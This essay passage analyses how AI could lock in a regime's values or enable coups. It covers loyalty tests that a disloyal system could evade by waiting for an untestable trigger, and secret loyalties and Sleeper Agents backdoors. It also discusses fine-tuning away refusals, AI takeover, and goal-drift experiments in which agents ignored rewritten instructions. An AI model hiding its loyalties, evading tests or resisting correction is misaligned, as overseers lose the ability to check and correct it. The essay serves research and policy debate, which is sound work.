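Most of the regime's other AI systems would have to keep learning in order to do their jobs, which might slowly change their values. So when a hard question came up, the regime would start a fresh copy of the original judge, which has learned nothing since the founding, and tell it only what it needed to know about the case. Because the briefing could sway the ruling, the regime would start several copies, give each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, and have them discuss the case. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this arrangement to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them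 what the Constitution means.

The working systems need different precautions. The regime can reset an AI clerk to the same well-tested state every morning, but an AI engineer needs knowledge accumulated over months, so copies that have spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. The regime would also put its systems through simulated crises, including chances to betray it, and inspect their internal computations for signs that they were trying to work out whether the crisis was real.

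Such tests could miss a disloyal system that waits for a signal its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest supervising a system whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested, or looking inside it for the intention to defect.

The last precaution is to forbid inquiry. If some argument reliably makes the judges doubt the doctrine, the regime could build a simple AI that recognises the argument and keeps the other systems away from it. It could also ban philosophy altogether or, in the extreme, stop all technological and social change so that no new cases arose. Even an incoherent doctrine could survive this way, because nobody would examine it closely enough to find the contradiction.

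All of this assumes that someone can align an AGI with the doctrine, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime would face an easier problem than AI companies do, because it would need only human-level systems. If it had no rivals, it could use slow and expensive methods, and it could tolerate small mistakes about what the founders wanted. They add that if alignment isn't solved, misaligned AI systems might take over, so humans probably wouldn't be left in charge of a world that could still change.

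### What copies can correct

Digital data can last a very long time because intact copies can repair damaged ones. Suppose that a regime stores the answer to one yes-or-no question on several machines, each of which has a 1% chance per year of corrupting it. Once a year the regime compares the copies and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. It loses the answer only if most of the machines fail in the same year. With three machines, the chance that at least two of them fail is

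*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003*

or about 0.03%. With more machines it falls quickly:

| Machines | Chance per year that a majority fails | Average time until the regime loses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | about 3,400 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 100,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | about 3 million years |
| 9 | 0.000001% | about 80 million years |

Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and engineers have codes that give the same protection with much less copying. The method also works for long calculations. A computer can split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion requires roughly twice as many machines.

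These figures hold only if the machines fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each machine's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bug that corrupts every copy at once. Each machine still fails 1% of the time, but a majority of five now fails about 0.1% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as before. Adding more machines can't bring the figure below 0.1%.

It is fair to assume that stray hardware faults occur independently, but not that copies of an AI make judgments independently. Error correction ensures that a machine stores its data and runs its program correctly, but a program running correctly can still change the AI's values. If five copies of the judge all read a good argument that the doctrine is cruel, all five might conclude that the doctrine should go, even though their data is intact and each copy reasons exactly as its designers intended. Error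 correction would not prevent this, because the vote is unanimous and no copy has malfunctioned.

Values could also shift in less obvious ways. A goal usually refers to other concepts, such as "the nation" or "a person", and if an AI comes to understand the concept differently, the goal changes with it. An AI might avoid this if its goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, and keeping redundant copies of that file would then be most of what is needed to preserve them. But AGI may instead spread its values across many habits and intuitions, as humans, the only example of general intelligence so far, seem to do.

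Giving the copies different briefings is meant to make their errors more independent. This should catch drift that depends on chance, such as which argument a copy heard first. It won't catch drift caused by an argument that persuades every copy in any order, so the design depends on the ban on inquiry more than it first appears to.

### Rulers, heirs and subjects who stay convinced

An AI judge could preserve a doctrine after everyone who believed in it was gone. MacAskill describes three other ways to stop generational change, all of which ensure that the doctrine still has believers.

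The simplest way to preserve a doctrine is for its rulers not to die, either because they have become digital, like the Stalin MacAskill imagines, or because medicine has ended ageing. MacAskill points out that this would also give selfish rulers a reason to plan for the distant future, since they would be there to enjoy it. But a long life doesn't fix a person's values, so immortality alone seems better at preserving a ruler than a doctrine. Mao changed his mind often in his 82 years, and an immortal ruler would have much longer to do so.

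Rulers could also design their successors to agree with them. After AGI, most new minds would probably be artificial, and whoever made them could choose their values. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's values as well. MacAskill notes that this could stop a society's morals from changing even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because old scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, a free society could end it by accident if every parent designed their children to share their views.

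The third way is for people to make their own convictions permanent. People who could edit their own minds precisely might choose to make their religious faith immune to evidence, or to prove their loyalty to a party by making it irrevocable. Others might do so under social pressure. Some edits would also prevent their own reversal, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher combined with a desire to keep that desire.

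Self-modification would make immortality much more dangerous, because a ruler who never died could also prevent himself from changing his mind. A party could even make this modification a condition of office. A committee that could inspect and edit a candidate's convictions would know what he would do in power, which the Politburo did not know when it chose Gorbachev.

A regime that had designed its own subjects might not need terror, as MacAskill expects. In Kuran's terms, nobody's private preferences would differ from their public ones, so there would be no hidden opposition for a protest to set off. Caplan thought totalitarian states used most of their brutality to remake human nature, and this regime would have an easier way to do that. The regime's founding could still be violent, because the people alive then would have formed their own opinions.

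*AGI and Lock-in* gives a different reason to expect less repression. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, including that of the police and army, the regime would hardly need to care what its human subjects thought. It would need to suppress only ideas that could destabilise the AI systems. People might then be free to criticise the doctrine in print, as Kant wanted, but have no prospect of changing it.

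### Does everything rot?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doesn't think immortality brings stable values. He cites long-lived firms and nations, as well as software, which is also immortal but changes and "consistently rots". He also doubts that anyone will build an AGI with its values in a separate, protected module.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson suspects that a world government would rot as large programs and legal systems do. Programmers keep altering a large program to add features and suit new hardware. These haphazard changes make parts that used to be separate depend on each other, so each further change is harder, until the owners throw the program away and write a new one. Legal systems also grow tangled, and occasionally someone like the emperor Justinian has to simplify them.

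Software degrades because people change it or the systems it depends on. A program that nobody touches stays the same, which is why people can still play 1980s games on software that imitates the old machines. The regime could keep its original AI judge in this state forever. Human organisations change partly because their members retire and pursue their own interests, which AI officials built to enforce the doctrine wouldn't do.

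But the judge would be a small part of the regime. The systems that run its factories and courts would have to adapt, and eventually the regime would need to rewrite them from scratch. Like a change of ruler, each rewrite would put the doctrine at risk. Finnveden and his co-authors propose that the old systems test the new ones, which should be only slightly more capable than their testers. If each replacement still had a 0.1% chance of losing something essential without anyone noticing, the chance of the doctrine surviving a thousand replacements intact would be only about 37%.

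Hanson's examples also suggest that rot doesn't always lead to new values. A rotten program becomes inflexible and changes less. Older firms grow more slowly, though they don't seem to die at a higher rate. A world government might become slow, wasteful and incompetent while its doctrine stayed unchanged, especially if it had no rival to replace it. Rot is a stronger reason to doubt that such a regime could survive than to expect it to reform.

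### An old doctrine in a new world

A perfectly preserved doctrine may stop fitting the world. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this will happen to any fixed statement of values given to a powerful AI, because the AI's own work will change what the words mean. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, which they take to mean explicit approval, before it does anything important. The assistant later becomes so good at building emotional rapport that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. Consent could now mean any explicit approval or only approval that nobody has manipulated. The original training can't settle which, because the distinction didn't exist when the developers trained the assistant. Spizzirri thinks the trouble begins when a specification stops updating in response to the thing it governs.

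He wants to make AI systems behave well, so he regards a misfit as a failure. A tyrant might not mind a misfit, but would still have to decide what counts as keeping the doctrine. For example, if a creed requires every citizen to work for the state and machines come to do all the work, one loyal judge might rule that the duty has lapsed, and another that the state must invent pointless jobs.

MacAskill's ghosts have the same problem, because a person's judgment can change. A regime that wanted to store Madison's judgment would have to choose which year's version to keep. In 1791 he told Congress that the Constitution gave it no power to charter the national bank Hamilton wanted, but in 1816, as president, he signed the charter of another one.

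Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask how anyone could tell drift from a sensible response to new facts, and they propose three signs of drift:

- The informed judge's wishes plainly contradict values that the original judge stated clearly.
- A less-informed copy, hearing a fair summary of the informed judge's reasoning, is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The ruling depends on things that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

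These signs would reveal gross betrayals, but they wouldn't settle the case of the idle workers, where two loyal copies might disagree. The regime could then enforce either answer. That choice would be arbitrary, but it would hardly weaken the lock-in, because a doctrine might be reinterpreted for centuries within the same narrow range of values. The regime's subjects could be worse off than under the founder, since they would have to obey rules that no longer served even his purposes.

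Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid but are less sure of those about aligning AI and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to the idea that total stability is possible, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a regime could stay stable if it were willing to give up economic growth and new technology, since it would then meet few new situations. Few rulers could safely do this while they still had rivals.

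### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Some philosophers think that there are moral truths which careful thinkers would eventually discover, whatever they believed at first. If so, any AI judge that thought hard enough about a cruel doctrine would abandon it, however loyal it was at the start. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that this could happen, and say that their claim would then fail for any institution that took philosophy seriously.

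Even if honest reflection would lead people to converge on the same values, institutions that refused to reflect could still lock in a doctrine. A ruler who suspected that reflection would destroy his doctrine would have a strong reason to forbid it, and an AI system designed to enforce the doctrine would give him a way to do so. The prospect of convergence therefore offers little comfort to people living under a regime that has banned philosophy, though it is more encouraging for the period before lock-in, when a ruler might still be willing to reflect.

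Even if moral truths exist, they can affect the doctrine only if the ruler looks for them and cares about what he finds. MacAskill points out that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents, and a dictator never has to face opponents. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. The abolition of slavery suggests that argument can help, but abolitionists needed a parliament that could act on their arguments.

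### Goal drift in today's AI agents

Nobody can test an AGI institution, but researchers have begun to measure whether existing AI systems keep to their goals. They mostly study agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own. An agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time is called goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made four models manage the investments of a fictional firm. Each agent had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a message from pension funds that needed higher returns, but never an order to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the share of its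 budget that each agent invested according to its goal with the share it had invested without this pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent to pursue its "one and only goal" and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

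Agents had more trouble returning to their main goal after pursuing a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters on the temporary goal. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), though it was sometimes a little slow to sell the wrong stocks it already held. In general, the agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones.

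Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying patterns in their own past behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence only suggestive.

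Newer models do much better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) pressured several of them with strongly worded instructions for 30 quarters and found almost no drift except in GPT-4o mini, which they had included for comparison. They then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its goal throughout the trading experiments. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they had to rank hospital patients, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

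Five sound agents that inherit the same corrupted record aren't fully independent. They may all make the same error, and a vote among them would then confirm it. The design is meant to avoid this by starting fresh copies and keeping supervisors at some distance from the work. The experiment doesn't test that arrangement, because the models continued the earlier agent's work as if it were their own and nobody asked them to audit it.

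In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A regime might welcome AI officials that ignored a reformer's new orders out of habit, but it would be less pleased if they also ignored attempts to correct bad habits.

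A fresh judge needs a briefing, and briefings can drift too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own memory gradually distorts it, and how biases that build up there can shift its goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, adds that summaries made for a particular task may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up for a while, because the rule seems irrelevant until someone breaks it. A doctrine's rarely used prohibitions could disappear the same way unless the regime always went back to the original.

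Other failures look more like accidents. *The Horizon Gap* also discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovers. These meltdowns show no clear link to how full the model's working memory is. Resets and majority votes should deal with them fairly well, as long as the copies don't all melt down at once.

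The goals in the trading experiments came from written instructions, added to whatever values the models had acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) suggests that those trained values matter, because its coding agents broke their instructions more often when the pressure appealed to values connected with safety. Arike and colleagues had similarly found that messages appealing to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm worked best. A ruler who only instructed a commercial model to enforce his doctrine might therefore find it drifting back towards the values its makers had trained into it. He would do better to train the doctrine in from the start, but these experiments don't measure how stable such goals would be.

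An AI system can also overstep its authority without having drifted. If a company tests a new model and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within the scope it was given, its goal may have shifted during the task, or it may have been misaligned from the start. Either way, a regime that handed its courts to such a system would be taking a large risk.

These experiments are evidence against assuming that copying an AI is enough to preserve its goals, or that several AI systems will make independent mistakes. They do not show that stable AGI is impossible. The agents worked without the resets, supervisors and votes that the design relies on, and their developers built them to be useful in many jobs, not to preserve one set of values above everything else. Even the longest runs are weak evidence about what would happen over centuries.

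Results improved greatly between the 2025 and 2026 trading experiments, even allowing for the clearer instructions in the later one. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction by the people in charge of them. Businesses want agents that follow instructions for weeks without supervision, so ordinary commercial research may produce much of the reliability that a permanent regime would need.

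## How AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

AI officials that never stopped enforcing a doctrine would help a regime last. They could also help someone take power, because rulers have so far needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused.

### Soldiers, clerks and taxpayers

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume wondered why the many obey the few so readily when the many are always stronger. Hume thought a Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like cattle but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The guards had to believe that the emperor had a right to rule, or that he would pay them, or at least that the other guards would obey.

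When too few people believe these things, a seizure of power can fail within days. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the city. He gave up after four days. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law within about three hours of the declaration.

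Powell and Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups* (2011) counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. Mass protest also works partly because people the ruler depends on refuse to cooperate. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or expel an occupier between 1900 and 2006. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute some of the gap to soldiers and officials changing sides, which they do more readily when they aren't under attack. Peaceful campaigns may also have been more common where the regime was already weak, so the gap probably overstates the effect of nonviolence.

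But a ruler can often replace the people who refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led the troops in, and the army court-martialled him. His refusal would have mattered far more if several other generals had joined him.

Rulers have also needed money. Charles I of England governed without a parliament for eleven years, then had to call one in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Some political scientists think that rulers who can live off oil have less reason to make such concessions. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that among 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer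 period and found no such effect, so the question remains open. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) extends the worry to AI, arguing that if machines produced nearly all of a country's wealth, its government could fund itself without needing its citizens to be healthy, educated or content.

### What changes when AI does the work

Suppose a president needs all ten garrisons around the capital to obey an illegal order, and each commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

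*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

If ten copies of a single AI model command the garrisons and the model has the same 10% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all refuse or all obey. The chance of failure then falls to about 10%. The president could reduce it further by testing the model on simulated orders and retraining it until it obeyed every time, which he could not do with ten generals.

Plotters also have to recruit, and anyone they approach may report them. Unsure soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so one visible refusal can start a cascade like those Kuran described among protesters. An AI workforce would remove both dangers if it really was loyal.

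AI can't yet replace everyone a ruler depends on. A language model can read intercepted messages or draft orders, but it can't guard a street, and a ruler would need very large numbers of robots or drones to replace his infantry. He would also need people to run the data centres and power stations and repair the machines. They would be far fewer than an army, so he could watch them more closely and pay them better, but each would have more power to stop him. AI would probably shrink the group a ruler has to keep happy long before it let him rule without anyone's support.

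### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of this danger. It argues that AI more broadly capable than humans would let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state, and that this could happen in an established democracy. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also discussed it in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

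One danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. A government might build AI systems to follow orders from the top because most armies and ministries already work through a chain of command. But soldiers swear their oaths to a constitution or a country, and many legal systems require them to refuse plainly criminal orders. A government that replaced soldiers with AI systems could forget to make those systems refuse such orders too.

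The people who train an AI model could also make it secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves perfectly in every test but still serves them when it matters. If developers then used that model to build later ones, the loyalty could spread to systems that nobody had deliberately corrupted. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a simple kind of hidden behaviour is already possible. The researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it taught some models to hide it better. A single trigger is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, but the result shows that a model can pass ordinary tests while hiding behaviour its makers know about and its testers don't.

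The third part of the argument is that someone with exclusive access to AI far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking could outmanoeuvre everyone else, even without an army at the outset. AI companies usually test their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a few people already have exclusive access for months. This access has not been enough to threaten a government, but the advantage would grow if AI began to improve quickly during that time.

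### From control of AI to control of a state

An elected president who intends to stay in office after losing the next election might begin by buying AI systems for the army and the ministries, reasonably arguing that they are cheaper and faster than staff. At this stage the legislature could insist that the systems put the law above any official's orders, and the companies could refuse to supply systems that don't. As the systems improve and take over more posts, generals, unions and civil service commissions could still demand that humans keep the jobs in which refusing an order would matter most, such as those that authorise the use of force.

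The president then uses the systems against opponents, perhaps by having them search everyone's records for something to prosecute. Judges and journalists could expose this, though they would have fewer insiders to tell them about it. Later, the president loses the election and ignores the result. Whether the president stays in power then depends on whether the AI systems obey, as it would once have depended on soldiers.

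It is therefore most effective to stop such a president early, before anything illegal has happened. A soldier can wait for an unlawful order and then refuse it, but legislators have to imagine that order years ahead, while deciding on a procurement budget, and anyone who raises the possibility will sound paranoid.

The leaders of an AI company would start with better AI but no army or legal authority. They would first need to keep their best system to themselves and let it do more of the company's research, so that fewer employees knew what it could do. Employees could warn the public, and a board or a regulator could demand to know who had access. To give the system a hidden loyalty, the leaders would have to hide it from their own security staff and any outside auditors. They would then need a government or an army to adopt the system. A government that bought from several independent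 companies, and used each company's systems to check the others, would be much harder to capture. After that, the remaining obstacles would be human forces and any AI systems that did not share the loyalty.

A president would need a company's engineers, and a company would need a state's authority, so each can block the other. But an alliance would remove several obstacles at once.

Either plan could also fail because the AI did not do what its owner wanted. A ruler who had replaced human staff to prevent refusals would have few trusted people left to check the AI. An AI with its own goals could help with the takeover and then keep the power. This risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are often not careful, and losing power to the AI would not help everyone else.

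### What surveillance has done so far

No one has staged a coup with an AI workforce, so the best evidence about AI and political control comes from surveillance. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an early form of it in China, where the police built a national network of digital records in the 2000s. Counties received the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties still waiting for it. After the system arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

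Xu's explanation is that a dictator who doesn't know who his enemies are has to keep the whole population fairly content, but once he can identify them, he can arrest a few people and spend less on everybody else. If Xu is right, better information makes a ruler less dependent on ordinary people even when humans still do all the policing. The comparison assumes that counties that received the system earlier would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

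*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. It took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them with government purchasing records for 2013 to 2019. Those records included 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

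Local police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. These purchases alone can't show whether the technology worked, because the police bought most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how places responded to weather, which affects how much people protest and which the police cannot control. Weather that favors protest led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more facial recognition. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because places with more AI were richer or more modern.

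Police departments that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired had skilled desk jobs. This is a small example of AI replacing people whom a regime depends on. It also supports the expectation that a regime will depend on fewer people before it depends on none, since the departments still needed desk staff to use the system.

The same study found that the regime's spending helped the industry. Two years after winning its first contract from a police force in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than would otherwise be expected, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation could therefore strengthen each other. That would weaken Caplan's dilemma, in which a closed regime falls behind its rivals.

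Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability. Their data also come from news reports, so the technology may partly have changed which events journalists heard about. Reducing the unrest that follows good or bad weather also falls far short of preventing all unrest. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, and the police used phone records to trace some protesters.

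In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on the Communist Party's organisation and on millions of informants, with technology as a supplement. The same cameras might be much less useful to a state without such a party.

Language models could change this because, like informants' handlers, they can read a great deal of text and pick out what matters. In an October 2025 report on misuse of its products, OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. *The Party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) describes China's police, courts and prisons adopting AI as well. Both reports are evidence of what officials are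 trying to do, but nobody has yet repeated the weather test for language models, so how much they add to a regime's control is unknown.

### Help for opponents, and false alarms

Digital tools have also helped people to organise against governments. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied the Russian protests of 2011. The social network VK had spread early to the home towns of students who happened to have been at university with its founder, so some of the variation in its use was unrelated to politics. A 10% increase in VK's share of a city's population raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. VK seems to have increased protest by making it easier to coordinate, since it did not make people more critical of the government.

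Opponents can use the same technology as the police. During mass protests in Belarus in 2020, the Belarusian technologist Andrew Maximov demonstrated software that identified masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. Officers who expect to be named may hesitate to beat people.

These advantages may not last, because a state can take over the tools its opponents rely on. VK's founder lost control of the company in 2014 to businessmen close to the Kremlin. A state can also order a phone company to hand over its records, which its opponents can't do. The balance between them depends a good deal on who owns the networks and the most capable models.

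Surveillance is also expensive and error-prone. In data collected by Beraja and colleagues, public security agencies bought an average of 2,118 cameras per prefecture (a Chinese administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) every three months. When South Wales Police scanned crowds at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the system produced 2,470 matches, of which 2,297 were wrong.

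Facial recognition has improved greatly since 2017, but even an excellent system can flag mostly innocent people when its targets are rare. In a city of 10 million with 1,000 secret organisers, a system that catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else would flag 990 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in eleven of those flagged would be an organiser, and someone would have to investigate all 11,000 to find out which.

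A dictator may care less about false arrests than a democratic police force, and may even welcome the fear they cause. But people obey partly because they expect obedience to keep them safe. If the police often arrest loyal citizens, loyalty protects them less, and they have less to lose by joining the opposition. AI could do much of the checking more cheaply than police officers. This would reduce the harm from these errors, though AI might also repeat them.

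### AI systems that refuse

If refusal by soldiers and clerks has protected people from tyrants, an obvious safeguard is to build AI systems that refuse too. Anthropic tries to do this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and is acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

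OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, addresses the problem by ruling out particular harms. OpenAI commits to never letting its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and to not letting anyone use them to erode participation in civic life.

A model that followed such rules perfectly would be a more dependable obstacle than a human army, because the ruler could not bribe it or threaten its family. But all copies of the model would share the same weaknesses, so a ruler who found an argument or disguise that worked on one could use it on all of them. He could also divide a plot into many ordinary-looking tasks. Early steps towards a takeover are often legal, and a president who declares an emergency may be facing a real one. A model that refused too readily could disarm a legitimate government during an attack.

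The owner can also remove the refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Companies now guard their retraining services better, but that doesn't protect against the company itself or a government that has obtained the model. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A would-be ruler would most want specialised models for armies and intelligence agencies.

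*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) suggests a legal requirement for AI agents, at least those that do government work. They would have to refuse illegal orders, as human officials should, rather than act as "AI henchmen". One advantage is that private companies would not be choosing the rules. The requirement would help least against a ruler who had already captured the legislature or the courts, since he could have the law changed first.

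### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government's desire for fewer refusals has led to a conflict with Anthropic. In July 2025, the company signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted a promise that the military would keep its models out of weapons that act entirely on their own and out of mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to be free to use them for anything lawful.

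In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found Claude to be a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

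The department had relied on a different law for each decision, and Anthropic challenged both. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the first. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

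The D.C. Circuit majority's reasons for upholding Anthropic's exclusion matter for any safeguard that relies on AI refusing. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of the government's evidence. At one agency, Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and the company had complained that a possible operation would go against its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable. They also held that the law doesn't require a supplier to have hostile intentions to be excluded. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model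 after delivery.

The ruling doesn't stop companies from training their models to refuse, but it lets the department exclude a supplier that does. This gives other companies that want military contracts a reason not to.

The department has a serious argument, and it should matter to anyone worried about a takeover by an AI company. An army that needs an AI company's permission to act has handed part of its power to the head of that company, whom voters did not elect and cannot remove the way they can remove a president. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. In 2021, for example, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not think it needed a warrant. With AI to analyse it, such data could support mass surveillance without anyone breaking the law.

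On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

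Anthropic remains excluded for now. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because it would not allow uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reports the interview, adds that the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. A company may therefore struggle to enforce its terms of use once an army has its model.

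### Laws on armies and police

Laws, rather than contracts, could settle some of these questions. Since 1878 the Posse Comitatus Act has generally barred US federal troops from enforcing domestic law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use them in some emergencies, and the president largely decides when one exists. In 2023 a Defense Department directive required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. It did not require a human to approve each attack, and a later secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

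The European Union's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, though police may still use it for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. The act doesn't apply to military or national security systems, so it leaves out the institutions that have carried out most coups. These exemptions are understandable, since few governments will let a general AI law govern their armies.

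### Shared control and outside audits

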